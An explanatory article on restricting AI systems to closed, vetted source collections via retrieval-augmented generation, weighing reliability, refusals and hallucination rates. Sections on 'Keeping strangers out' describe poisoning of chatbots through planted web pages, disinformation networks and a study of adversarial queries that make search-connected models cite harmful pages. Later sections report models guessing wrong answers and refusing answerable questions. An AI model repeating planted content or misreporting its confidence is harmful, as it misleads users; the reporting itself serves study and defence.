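# Restricting AI answers to closed, vetted collections of sources as a safety measure

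## How an AI system is restricted to vetted sources

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question from what it learned in training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Alternatively, software can first look up relevant documents and give them to the model along with the question, so the model can use them in its answer.

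Readers can check an answer based on a retrieved document by opening the document, but they cannot look up the source of an answer based on parametric knowledge. Parametric knowledge also stops at the date when training ended, and nobody can correct a single entry in it the way an editor corrects an encyclopaedia. A model that relies on it states false claims as fluently as true ones.

Some organisations limit the documents an AI system can look up to a set chosen in advance, such as a legal publisher's case-law database, a hospital's clinical guidelines or a public body's own articles. The collection is a closed corpus if the system can retrieve from nothing else, and it is vetted if named people or an institution checked and approved the documents before they were added. The restriction is meant to keep bad sources out of the answers and to prevent hallucinations, which are false statements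 or statements that the system presents as backed by a source that does not back them (studies differ on the exact definition). A closed corpus keeps out bad sources about as well as the vetting was done. Preventing hallucinations is harder because of how these systems work.

The underlying technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using documents retrieved for the question. In IBM Research's *What is retrieval-augmented generation?*, Luis Lastras compares RAG to an open-book exam, and relying only on what the model learned in training to a closed-book one. With a closed corpus, the system can retrieve documents only from the vetted collection.

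*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. It described a system that joined a text generator of 400 million parameters to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages. In one experiment, the researchers built separate indexes from Wikipedia as it stood in December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the system about 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates. With the index from the matching year, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the other year's index, accuracy fell to 12% and 4% respectively. Swapping the index was enough to change the answers without retraining the model, which shows why publishers later took an interest. The system was not designed as a safety measure, and Lewis and colleagues warned that Wikipedia, or any other external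 source, would probably never be entirely factual or free of bias.

Professional publishers began adopting this design in 2023, connecting language models to legal and medical collections that their editors already maintained. Some legal vendors advertised the results as "hallucination-free", and outside researchers later tested that claim.

### From document to cited answer

The chatbot of the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US standards agency NIST, is a small and unusually well-documented example. The NCCoE built it to help staff find and summarise cybersecurity guidance, and limited it to NIST publications. *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (Booth, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), the first draft of NIST Internal Report 8579, describes the team's choices, including some they regretted or had no hardware for.

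Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text of each document and splits it into chunks, since a search that returned a whole 200-page PDF would be little help. The simplest method cuts the text into chunks of a fixed number of tokens (words or fragments of words). It is fast, but it splits text mid-thought, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. Newer methods look for natural breaks in the text, or run the entire document through the encoding model before cutting it, so that each chunk's encoding reflects its surroundings. Booth and colleagues first split every PDF into pages and stored the file name, web address and page number with each page, because they wanted page-level citations. They capped chunks at 512 (tokens, presumably), the limit of their encoding model.

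Splitting documents into chunks can lose an answer. If a rule is at the bottom of one page and its exception is at the top of the next, no single chunk holds both. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore checks, before any search is run, whether the correct answer survives splitting at each chunk size. Models that accept very long inputs have not made splitting unnecessary. The maximum input length has grown from 128,000 tokens in GPT-4 to 10 million in Llama 4 Scout, according to *ChunkRank* (2026), but longer inputs still cost more, and Tang and colleagues add that models use them badly and tend to lose information in the middle.

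**Embedding and retrieval.** An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The NCCoE chatbot uses 768 numbers per chunk. When a question comes in, the same model turns it into a vector too, and a database returns the chunks that lie closest. In the version of Lewis and colleagues, the weight of a passage z for a question x is

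p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x)),

where d(z) is the vector of the passage and q(x) the vector of the question. The better the two line up, the more the passage counts. The system keeps only the top k passages. Booth and colleagues settled on three.

Matching by meaning is imprecise and can fail on section numbers, product codes and proper names. Older keyword search matches exact terms well but misses paraphrases. Many systems run both and merge the rankings, which Tang and colleagues call a robust default because the two methods fail in different cases.

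The first search has to be quick, so it compares vectors that the embedding model computed separately for the question and each passage. A slower model, called a reranker, then takes the question and one candidate passage together and scores the pair. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) explains that this improves precision. Only the best few passages go to the language model that writes the answer. The pipeline in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stores the top 20 reranked passages for later analysis and gives the language model five.

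**Prompting and writing.** The software now assembles the prompt: instructions, passages, question. Lewis and colleagues had the generator work from each passage separately and added up the results,

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) p(y|x, z),

so that an answer y scored high if well-matched passages z made it likely. Most current systems simply paste all the passages into one prompt. The NCCoE chatbot does something in between. The model answers from the first chunk alone, then receives the second chunk together with its earlier answer and revises where necessary, and then does the same with the third. If the chunks hold no answer, the reply should be "Answer not found in the context of NCCoE Documents".

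**Citing and checking.** The page number and link under the chatbot's answer come from data that the software stored when it split the documents. They identify a page that went into the prompt, but don't show whether that page supports the sentence above it or whether the model relied on it. Researchers measure those separately. Booth and colleagues found that the model sometimes made up an answer even when the prompt contained the right text, so they added a filter. The same model receives the response and the chunks again and is asked whether the chunks support the response. If the answer is no, the user doesn't see the response. This check is sensible and takes little extra computing, but because the same model (Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters) writes and checks the response, it is likely to miss some of its own errors. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that some hallucinated answers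 may still reach users.

NIST's *Development of an Internal-Use NCCoE Chatbot* (2025) gives only limited evidence of how well the chatbot works. Its builders tried it on about 100 questions and had an automatic grader mark the replies, but they checked only a very small subset by hand, and the grader frequently gave empty replies a score of 0.2. The draft also compares the chatbot with Meta AI and ChatGPT on a single question, about running a security scan described in a NIST guide. The chatbot returned menu-by-menu steps and a page number, while the other two returned generic advice. One question is too few to test whether the chatbot is better, and the draft announced that a revision would follow within weeks to better demonstrate that a RAG-based tool outperforms a generic model.

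In many newer systems, these steps no longer run in a fixed order. The model works as an agent that decides whether to search, what query to use, and when to stop. This does not by itself loosen the restriction, since an agent with access to only one closed index can search nothing else. But RAG systems are not always restricted to a closed collection, so a vendor who says that a product "uses RAG" reveals little about where its answers come from. The survey by Tang and colleagues covers methods that skip retrieval when the model rates its own knowledge as sufficient, methods that search the web when the retrieved passages look poor, and a method for medical questions in which the model writes its own background documents to fill gaps in the medical corpora.

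### Degrees of restriction

How strictly a system is restricted depends on which sources it can reach, what the model may do with them, and whether the limits are enforced by software or only requested in writing. The table lists the arrangements from loosest to strictest.

| Restriction | What holds it in place | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for preferred domains | The model's compliance | Any page on the web |
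| Allow-list in the search tool | Software | Any page on an approved site, checked or not |
| Closed index | Software | Whatever the model adds from training |
| Closed index, with an instruction to answer only from the passages | Software for the sources, the model's compliance for the writing | Additions from training when the instruction fails |
| The same, with every claim checked | A second pass by a model or a person | Errors that the checker misses |
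| Quoting only | Software that copies text from the passages | Passages that are wrong, outdated or beside the point |

A request in the prompt is weak. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, measured how weak at Evrópuvefur, a public information service on the European Union that the University of Iceland runs. They put 287 questions to a web-searching system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, once with a list of trusted domains in the prompt and once with that part removed. The list raised the share of citations to listed domains from 12% to 21%. Roughly four citations in five still went elsewhere. (An unlisted page is not necessarily a bad one. The experiment measured compliance with the list and nothing more.)

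The same list has a different effect when it is set in the search tool. OpenAI's *Web search*, a page for developers, describes a setting that limits searches to a list of up to 100 domains. If the developer leaves web search out of the configuration, asking for a search in the prompt does not turn it on. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the equivalent page for the Claude models, approving a domain also approves all its subdomains. A developer can limit an entry to one section of a site by adding a path, but this works only for searching. In the tool that opens whole pages, an entry with a path matches nothing. An allow-list therefore approves publishers and addresses, whether or not anyone has read the pages. Approving a newspaper's domain, for example, admits its opinion columns along with its reporting.

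Consumer products offer this choice too. In OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can restrict a research task to listed sites, or prioritise those sites while still allowing a search of the full web. The two options are next to each other in one menu, but only the first limits the task to a closed collection.

With a closed index, no query can retrieve a page outside it. Evrópuvefur's other mode works this way, using about 670 articles that experts wrote and editors approved. Its prompt also told the model to answer from those articles or say that they were insufficient, and the model mostly complied. Einarsson and colleagues report that 87% of the answers that reviewers marked as not answering the question included this disclaimer. This was a much better result than with the domain list, but no software enforces the instruction.

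Claim-by-claim checking comes in a weak and a strong form. The *Hybrid Retrieval* pipeline breaks answers into claims and compares each with the retrieved chunks, but only afterwards, from saved files. This audit can measure how often the system errs, but it cannot stop an error from reaching a reader. The NCCoE filter acts before the reader sees the response, but it passes or blocks the response as a whole. The strictest arrangement would check each claim and remove the unsupported ones before display.

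A system that can only quote its sources cannot invent a sentence, but it answers fewer questions correctly. Lewis and colleagues compared their generator with a system that extracts its answers word for word from Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the generator got 44.5% right and the extractor 41.5%, partly because a passage can contain clues to an answer without stating it. When none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, the generator was still right 11.8% of the time, while an extractor would score zero.

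### What the model learned in training remains

Those 11.8% improve accuracy but are a problem for anyone who wants a closed system. Some of those answers may rest on clues in the passages, but others must come from the model's parameters, which a closed index does not change. The model needs those parameters because they also hold its vocabulary, its grammar and whatever lets it follow an argument, and the facts cannot be switched off separately.

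Lewis and colleagues observed their system combining retrieved text with knowledge from training. As it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway from five retrieved documents, they tracked how much weight each document carried at each word. The document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* dominated as the title began, prompting the system to name the book, but its weight fell back to the level of the others after the title's first word. Once the generator had the opening words, it could complete the title without any documents, using what it had learned in training.

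In that case, the model's memory and the document agreed. When they disagree, models often ignore the document, according to the research summarised in Augenstein's (2026) keynote *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. This is a particular problem for a vetted corpus. Suppose that a medical body lowers a recommended dose. The corpus contains the new guideline, but the training data contained many copies of the old one. Organisations vet their sources to handle cases like this, yet these are the cases where the old text influences the model most. The index-swapping experiment with world leaders shows that retrieved text can override memory in most such conflicts, at least for short factual answers in a system trained for the purpose. It did not do so every time, though search failures may explain some of the misses.

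Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to keep models from learning facts during training. They replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184, and trained small models from scratch on the result. For comparison, they trained a matching version of each model on the unaltered text. Without documents, the placeholder models could recall almost nothing. With passages from a keyword search of Wikipedia, the 1.7-billion-parameter placeholder model scored 63.4 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, compared with 52.8 for the matching model. It also declined to answer more often, on 17% of the questions instead of 10%.

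This is decent evidence that memorised facts interfere with reading, but the method is not close to being a usable product. The largest of these models had 3 billion parameters, the name-recognition software missed 10 to 13% of the names, and numbers and dates were deliberately left in the text. An organisation that restricts its index to vetted sources today still uses a model that has learned from much of the open web.

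### Four points of failure

Engineers divide the pipeline in various ways. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, count six stages from raw sources to delivered response. For locating errors, four points are enough:

- **Corpus:** the collection lacks the answer, or holds a wrong or outdated one.
- **Retrieval:** the answer is in the collection, but the search does not bring up the passage, or splitting has broken it apart.
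- **Writing:** the right passage is in the prompt and the answer is wrong anyway.
- **Citation:** the reference does not back the statement it stands beside, even if the statement is true.

An example with invented numbers shows how errors add up. Users ask 1,000 questions of a system with a closed index and an instruction to answer only from the retrieved passages. The corpus covers 800 of the questions, and the search finds the right passage for 720 of them. From those passages, the model writes 684 correct answers and 36 wrong ones. The other 280 questions lack the right passage, 200 because the corpus has none and 80 because the search missed it. The system declines to answer 252 of these and guesses wrongly on 28.

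| | Questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage in the prompt | 720 | 684 | 0 | 36 |
| No right passage in the prompt | 280 | 0 | 252 | 28 |
| Total | 1,000 | 684 | 252 | 64 |

The system answered 748 of 1,000 questions, and 64 of those answers (8.6%) were wrong. A vendor could also divide by all 1,000 questions and report an error rate of 6.4%. Both figures are correct, so a buyer needs to know which one the vendor is reporting.

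More than half of the wrong answers, 36 of 64, arose with the right passage in the prompt, so vetting the sources could not have prevented them. At the same rates, finding all 800 passages would raise the number of correct answers from 684 to 760 but reduce the wrong ones only from 64 to 60, because the model would also misread a few of the extra passages. Much more depends on whether the system declines when it should. If it guessed on half of the 280 questions for which it lacked the right passage, and got those guesses wrong, it would give 176 wrong answers out of 860, or 20.5%. It would still seem more helpful to a casual user because it would answer more questions.

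A system may refuse a question that its corpus covers because retrieval missed the relevant source. If the system declines equally often in both groups of unanswerable questions, 72 of its 252 refusals are of this kind. The user gets the same message whether or not the corpus covers the question, and may conclude that no guidance exists. Booth and colleagues believe that retrieval causes most failures to respond in such a pipeline, though they give no count. In a corpus with large gaps, missing sources could easily cause more of them.

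Citation errors do not appear in the table. A correct answer that links to the wrong page is still counted among the 684, though a lawyer who follows the link will find no support for the answer there. Tang and colleagues observe that a score for final answers alone also fails to separate cases where the search missed the evidence from cases where the model had the evidence but did not use it. An operator who sees only the 8.6% cannot tell whether to buy more documents, repair the search or change the model.

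## The case for answering only from vetted sources

People who consult a court database, a drug reference or a government website rely on the institution behind it and blame that institution when an answer is wrong, as New York City found when its chatbot for businesses told firms to break the law. Einarsson and colleagues write in their Icelandic study that users of a public service expect the institution to stand behind the facts and the sources, not just provide a plausible paragraph. Legal and medical publishers share this concern and also have a commercial one, because their customers pay for the editors' checking. Security teams worry that if outsiders can write the text a model reads, attackers can too.

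These concerns lead to four arguments for a closed, vetted corpus. A person can accept one of them and reject the others.

### Traceability and correction

The traceability argument runs as follows.

1. Someone who acts on an answer about law, medicine or public policy needs to be able to check it and to know who is responsible for it.
2. Every document in a vetted corpus has a person or institution that approved it.
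3. The system answers only from those documents and links to the passage it used.
4. Therefore, every answer leads back to a document that someone is responsible for.

Web-searching chatbots also provide links, but in a vetted corpus someone is responsible for each page. The articles behind Evrópuvefur's curated mode come from 87 contributors, and a reader who finds a mistake knows whom to write to. Readers can't count on that with pages from a web search, and the experts who reviewed Evrópuvefur's web answers objected to at least one source in 35% of them. The third premise is the weak one, because a linked page may not support the answer.

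The argument about correction starts from the fact that vetting is never perfect.

1. Any collection contains some errors, and parts of it go out of date.
2. The owner of a closed corpus can find the faulty document and replace it.
3. The system's answers follow the documents it retrieves.
4. Therefore, one edit corrects every later answer that depends on that document.

Nobody can edit a model's parameters this way. On the open web, a false page belongs to someone else, who may have published the falsehood deliberately. An operator can block that page's address, but the same claim may be on many other sites.

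The index-swapping experiment with world leaders supports the third premise, and newer products also depend heavily on what they retrieve. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six web-connected chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Retrieval failures accounted for over 70% of the errors. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always answered correctly. This suggests that whoever controls the documents controls most of the answers, although the chatbots searched the open web and chose from five options.

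Owners can keep a vetted collection up to date, but they do not always do so. Evrópuvefur's archive dates from 2011 to 2013, and nobody had updated it by the time the experts began their review.

### Recognising when there is no answer

A system with a closed corpus can also find that it has nothing on a subject.

1. If the corpus does not cover a question, the search returns only poor matches, and the system can recognise this.
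2. A search of the open web nearly always returns something on the topic, whether or not it is reliable.
3. In some fields, a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.
4. Therefore, in those fields, a system that can come up empty and decline is safer than one that always finds something to repeat.

The record of general chatbots fits this argument. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims circulating in the news. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of responses that repeated the claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Between those audits, developers gave the chatbots access to the web and had them answer more prompts instead of declining, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Both changes made the chatbots more useful and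 accurate on some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Perplexity, an answer engine, debunked every false claim in the 2024 test but repeated almost half in the 2025 test.

The increase can't all be attributed to web search, because the developers made two changes at about the same time and different false claims were circulating in the two years.

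### Keeping strangers out

The security argument is the shortest of the four.

1. Anyone can publish a web page, and a web-connected model may retrieve and repeat it.
2. Only people whom the owner has authorised can add documents to a vetted corpus.
3. Therefore, a stranger cannot change the system's answers just by publishing something.

Attackers can poison closed collections too, but they first have to get a document into one. Anyone can publish a document on the open web, and several people have tested how much attackers can achieve by doing so.

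A March 2025 NewsGuard audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda ("truth"), a pro-Kremlin network of 150 domains, 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in a year, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, the news site Nukta reported.

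Sadeghi and Blachez believe the network was writing for AI models rather than human readers. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned Moscow propagandist, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this account. They criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full prompts and coding rules, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. (The 48.2% suggests that NewsGuard did try to separate the two. Without the coding rules, outsiders cannot tell how well it succeeded.)

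In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test, entering 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims into ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 responses. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Of all 416 responses, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and just four of those used it to support a falsehood. All 34 came from the ten prompts about very specific claims, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia, and none from the three about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids, topics with so little reputable coverage that a search returns whatever exists.

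Neither the 33% figure nor the 5% figure estimates how often ordinary users encounter Kremlin propaganda, because both teams started from Kremlin claims. Alyukov and colleagues used only 13 prompts, and a different 13 might have given a noticeably different rate. The two explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. A propagandist whose site cannot outrank the BBC on a major story has reason to write about things the BBC has not covered, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may create data voids deliberately.

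The security argument hardly depends on why the page was there. The chatbot repeated it because nothing better was available. A system limited to vetted documents would not have had the page, though it would probably have had no answer either. Alyukov and colleagues would rather fill the voids with good reporting and have search engines warn users about them.

In 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, created a data void and filled it. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he published an article on a personal website with little traffic. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, cited an invented contest in South Dakota and put Germain first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact.

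A reporter at Business Insider then tried to take the title with a rival article and failed. By then, more pages mentioned Germain's claim, including a BBC article that said it was untrue. One blog post had been enough to establish a claim on a subject nobody had written about, but displacing that claim was harder, at least in this one attempt. Alyukov and colleagues would expect this pattern.

Germain also found companies doing the same thing for money. In one case, AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company put online. An ordinary search result shows readers whose website a claim comes from, so they can allow for bias. Germain says people now tend to accept the AI answer without clicking the link.

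A user's question can lead a model to harmful material without anyone planting a page. In *When Search Goes Wrong*, which first appeared in October 2025, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write innocent-looking queries that make search-connected models cite harmful pages. The trained model wrote 1,500 queries, 100 for each combination of three tactics and five kinds of harmful content. The tactics were inserting keywords common on malicious sites, exaggerating, and asking the search-connected model to play a role. The kinds of content were harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual material and violence.

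The queries produced a harmful answer or citation 80.5% of the time against two OpenAI models and two Google models, compared with 11.6% for the best older method. In about three quarters of the successful cases, the answer was harmless but a cited page was harmful, so a filter that checks only the answer would have missed the problem.

The 80.5% is the rate a determined tester achieved against GPT-4o and early Gemini 2 models, which are now old, rather than a rate for normal use. A page counted as harmful if either of two automatic detectors flagged it, which probably added false alarms. The study also measured toxic content rather than false content, and someone asking about tax law is unlikely to come across many toxic pages. A vetted corpus would keep such pages out, but screening each page before the model cites it, as Ou and colleagues recommend, might also do this while leaving the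 web open.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots were still repeating false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. In July, Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims. They asked about each claim neutrally and then in the voice of someone who already believed it. The chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of the English responses and 33% of the Mandarin ones. The audits test different claims, so their figures do not show a trend. The July test also included some outdated models, such as Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0.

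NewsGuard's explanation now closely resembles that of Alyukov and colleagues. The chatbots did worse on claims about Taiwan (35%) than on claims about the West (20%). Lin and Blachez think this is because few international outlets report Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the search results.

Mistral, a French AI company, told NewsGuard that its chatbot relies on vetted websites and blacklists untrustworthy ones. The chatbot still repeated false claims 38% of the time across the two languages, once citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A blacklist allows every site that nobody has listed yet, so this kind of vetting is much weaker than having editors read the articles in a collection.

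Governments are willing to pay for this kind of influence. *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, an October 2026 column in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a fake American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, found that an advertising firm built the site and that the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. This is good evidence of intent, but it does not show that any chatbot's answers changed.

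### What the arguments assume

The case for vetted sources depends on the model staying within them. It can instead draw on its training or accept a false detail in the question. When Suzgun and colleagues slipped false details into their questions, chatbots that had scored 88–96% on accurate questions scored only 19–70%. The most easily misled one accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. A closed corpus does not stop users from asking such questions. If a nurse asks why a guideline halved a dose when it made no such change, the model has to detect that the passages don't mention one and tell the nurse.

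The sources must also be reliable, since closing a collection does not remove false claims already in it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited Pravda sites as sources. An organisation that copied Wikipedia into a closed index would have copied claims drawn from those sites and kept them after Wikipedia's editors removed them. Checking every document avoids this but costs money, and Ou and colleagues list the expense of building and maintaining specialised collections among the reasons developers turned to web search.

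Finally, a refusal has to cost little. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c and a refusal costs r. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering beats refusing when

p > (c − r) / (c + 1).

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and refusing does no harm, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If refusing instead does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold drops to 50%. The publisher of UpToDate, a clinical reference for doctors, defends its AI tool's refusals, and the harm from refusing may well be close to zero for a doctor who can ask a colleague. It is higher for a patient who has nobody else to ask, or who takes the same question to a chatbot that will answer anything.

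## The case for open generation and open web search

In open generation, a model answers from what it learned in training, with or without open web search. Its supporters argue that a closed corpus limits the answer to every question, because it keeps the model from using the many things it learned that the collection lacks. They accept that models sometimes invent facts, but they think developers can train models to guess less, and that taking away most of the sources is the wrong remedy.

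### What a frontier model already knows

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how much they can recall without documents. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. Software wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and they were meant to be so difficult that only an expert in the field would know the answer. For one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

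In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test, at 39%. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, yet Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right. No specialist collection covers as many fields as the test. Within a single field, though, the test overstates the model's advantage, because every question came from a published document. A collection that held those documents would contain all the answers, including those to the third of the questions that the best model gets wrong or doesn't answer.

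Supporters also argue that newer models reason better. A specialist product runs on whichever model its vendor last tested and installed, which may be a generation behind the one in a general chatbot. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that three general models outscored two specialised clinical tools, though the scores alone cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the collection.

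Knowledge from training is useful even when a system looks things up. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently. This applies to searching a closed index as well as the web.

### Questions that no collection anticipated

The archive of Evrópuvefur, the Icelandic service, stops in 2013, the year Iceland suspended its talks on joining the EU. In May 2026, the Icelandic parliament approved a 29 August referendum on whether to resume them. Einarsson and colleagues note that the archive often did not cover questions about the events of 2026. Editors had approved the archive's articles, but when the reviewers objected to one as a source, the reason was always that it was out of date.

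The owner of a collection can commission new articles, but someone has to write and approve them before users ask. During a referendum campaign, users may ask about a topic the day it comes up. Web search does not have this delay, and it answered far more of the Icelandic test questions than the archive did.

Other questions span several fields. Suppose an employer asks whether a worker who takes a certain painkiller may drive a forklift. A full answer needs a drug reference, workplace safety rules and employment law, and few publishers are likely to keep all three in one collection. A closed system would have to refuse or answer only the part its collection covers. The Icelandic test set included many questions of this sort, such as comparisons with Norway and disputes between political camps. However, a model wrote them, so they don't show how often real users ask such questions.

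Supporters count these refusals as harm, which lowers the certainty a system needs before it should answer.

### How retrieved passages can make an answer worse

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, found that adding an extra page, even from a good textbook, often makes a model's answers worse.

Each question was in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with one added sentence that used a term from a wrong answer in a way that had no clinical meaning. In one question, a boy with a urinary infection jokes that a mystery novel has a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o treated the joke as a clue and wrongly picked a single-stranded DNA virus. Across all the models and both kinds of distraction, accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9%. General open-source models lost about 11% and proprietary ones less than 4%.

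In a second experiment, the models received the original questions along with relevant excerpts from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. Most did worse, with changes ranging from a fall of 10.3% to a rise of 1.9%. How highly the search had ranked the excerpt made no significant difference.

*Harrison's* is about as well vetted as a source can be, so vetting does not prevent this kind of error. Retrieving from a textbook adds little on exam questions, though, because each question already contains the facts of the case and the models have already learned most of the medicine. An excerpt from a hospital's own dosing protocol would help more, because it was not in any model's training data.

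*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) used more misleading distractions. For each question, the researchers generated several irrelevant sentences for every wrong answer and kept the one that most misled a reference model. The accuracy of nine open-weight models, including medical and reasoning models, fell by 19 to 32 percentage points. A sentence about an aunt's parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers led a small Llama model to diagnose teardrop cells. The model's written reasoning described the parrot as a red herring but then used it as a clue. Instructing three models (two of the nine and one other) to ignore irrelevant text changed their accuracy on these questions by half a point or less.

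These figures are too high for a working product. The distracting sentences came from a stress test and were placed in the question rather than in a retrieved passage, and the largest of the nine models had 27 billion parameters. Vishwanath and colleagues found that stronger models were harder to distract, so the frontier models of late 2026 presumably lose less. The problem also looks fixable. When Hong and colleagues blocked a model's attention to the distracting sentence, accuracy returned almost to normal, and their automatic method for finding such sentences regained 17 to 23 points.

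The evidence for newer models concerns corrupted passages rather than irrelevant ones. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on multiple-choice questions with a corrupted knowledge base. The prompt did not tell the models to distrust the text. The main effects ranged from 10 to 71 percentage points, measured over four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity.

A court judgment often sets out the losing side's argument at length before rejecting it. If software splits the judgment into chunks, one chunk may contain a clear and confident statement of law that the court went on to reject. Encoding the whole document before splitting it helps the search find the right chunk, but the model writing the answer still receives only that chunk's text. A model answering from training may draw on many discussions of the case in its training data, including accounts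 of how the court ruled.

A closed system usually tells the model to answer only from the passages it is given, which bars it from using what it already knows. In the experiments of *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), the model was about six points more accurate with no documents at all than with the documents a normal search returned. Without documents, it correctly said that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers. With them, it replied that it did not have enough information, because the search had missed the relevant passage. When given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer any of the 147 questions.

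The questions were about well-known people and things, which favours answering from memory. On an obscure point of tax law, the same instruction would mostly suppress bad guesses. A defender of closed collections could fairly say that the model did what it was told, but the result does show that each time the search fails, the user loses an answer the model could have given.

### Whether models still guess

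Critics of open generation reply that a model without documents guesses when it does not know, and that users cannot tell its guesses from its knowledge. AA-Omniscience measures this tendency. Before each question, the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. The hallucination rate is then

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

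This is how often a model guessed when it could not answer a question correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version of the benchmark has 3,000 questions and allows no tools, so the models could not search the web or consult any document.

In late October 2026, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

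The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. For four models, the published accuracy, net score (right minus wrong) and hallucination rate are enough to estimate right and wrong answers as shares of all questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
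| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 70% |

Compared with Carbon, Opus 5.5 gives 7 more right answers per 100 questions and 12 more wrong ones. If refusals do no harm, Opus is the better choice only when a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If a refusal does as much harm as a right answer does good, the limit rises to a little over 2 times. This calculation counts partly right answers as refusals. The harm from a wrong answer or a refusal depends on who is asking and what else they can consult, so which model is safer does too.

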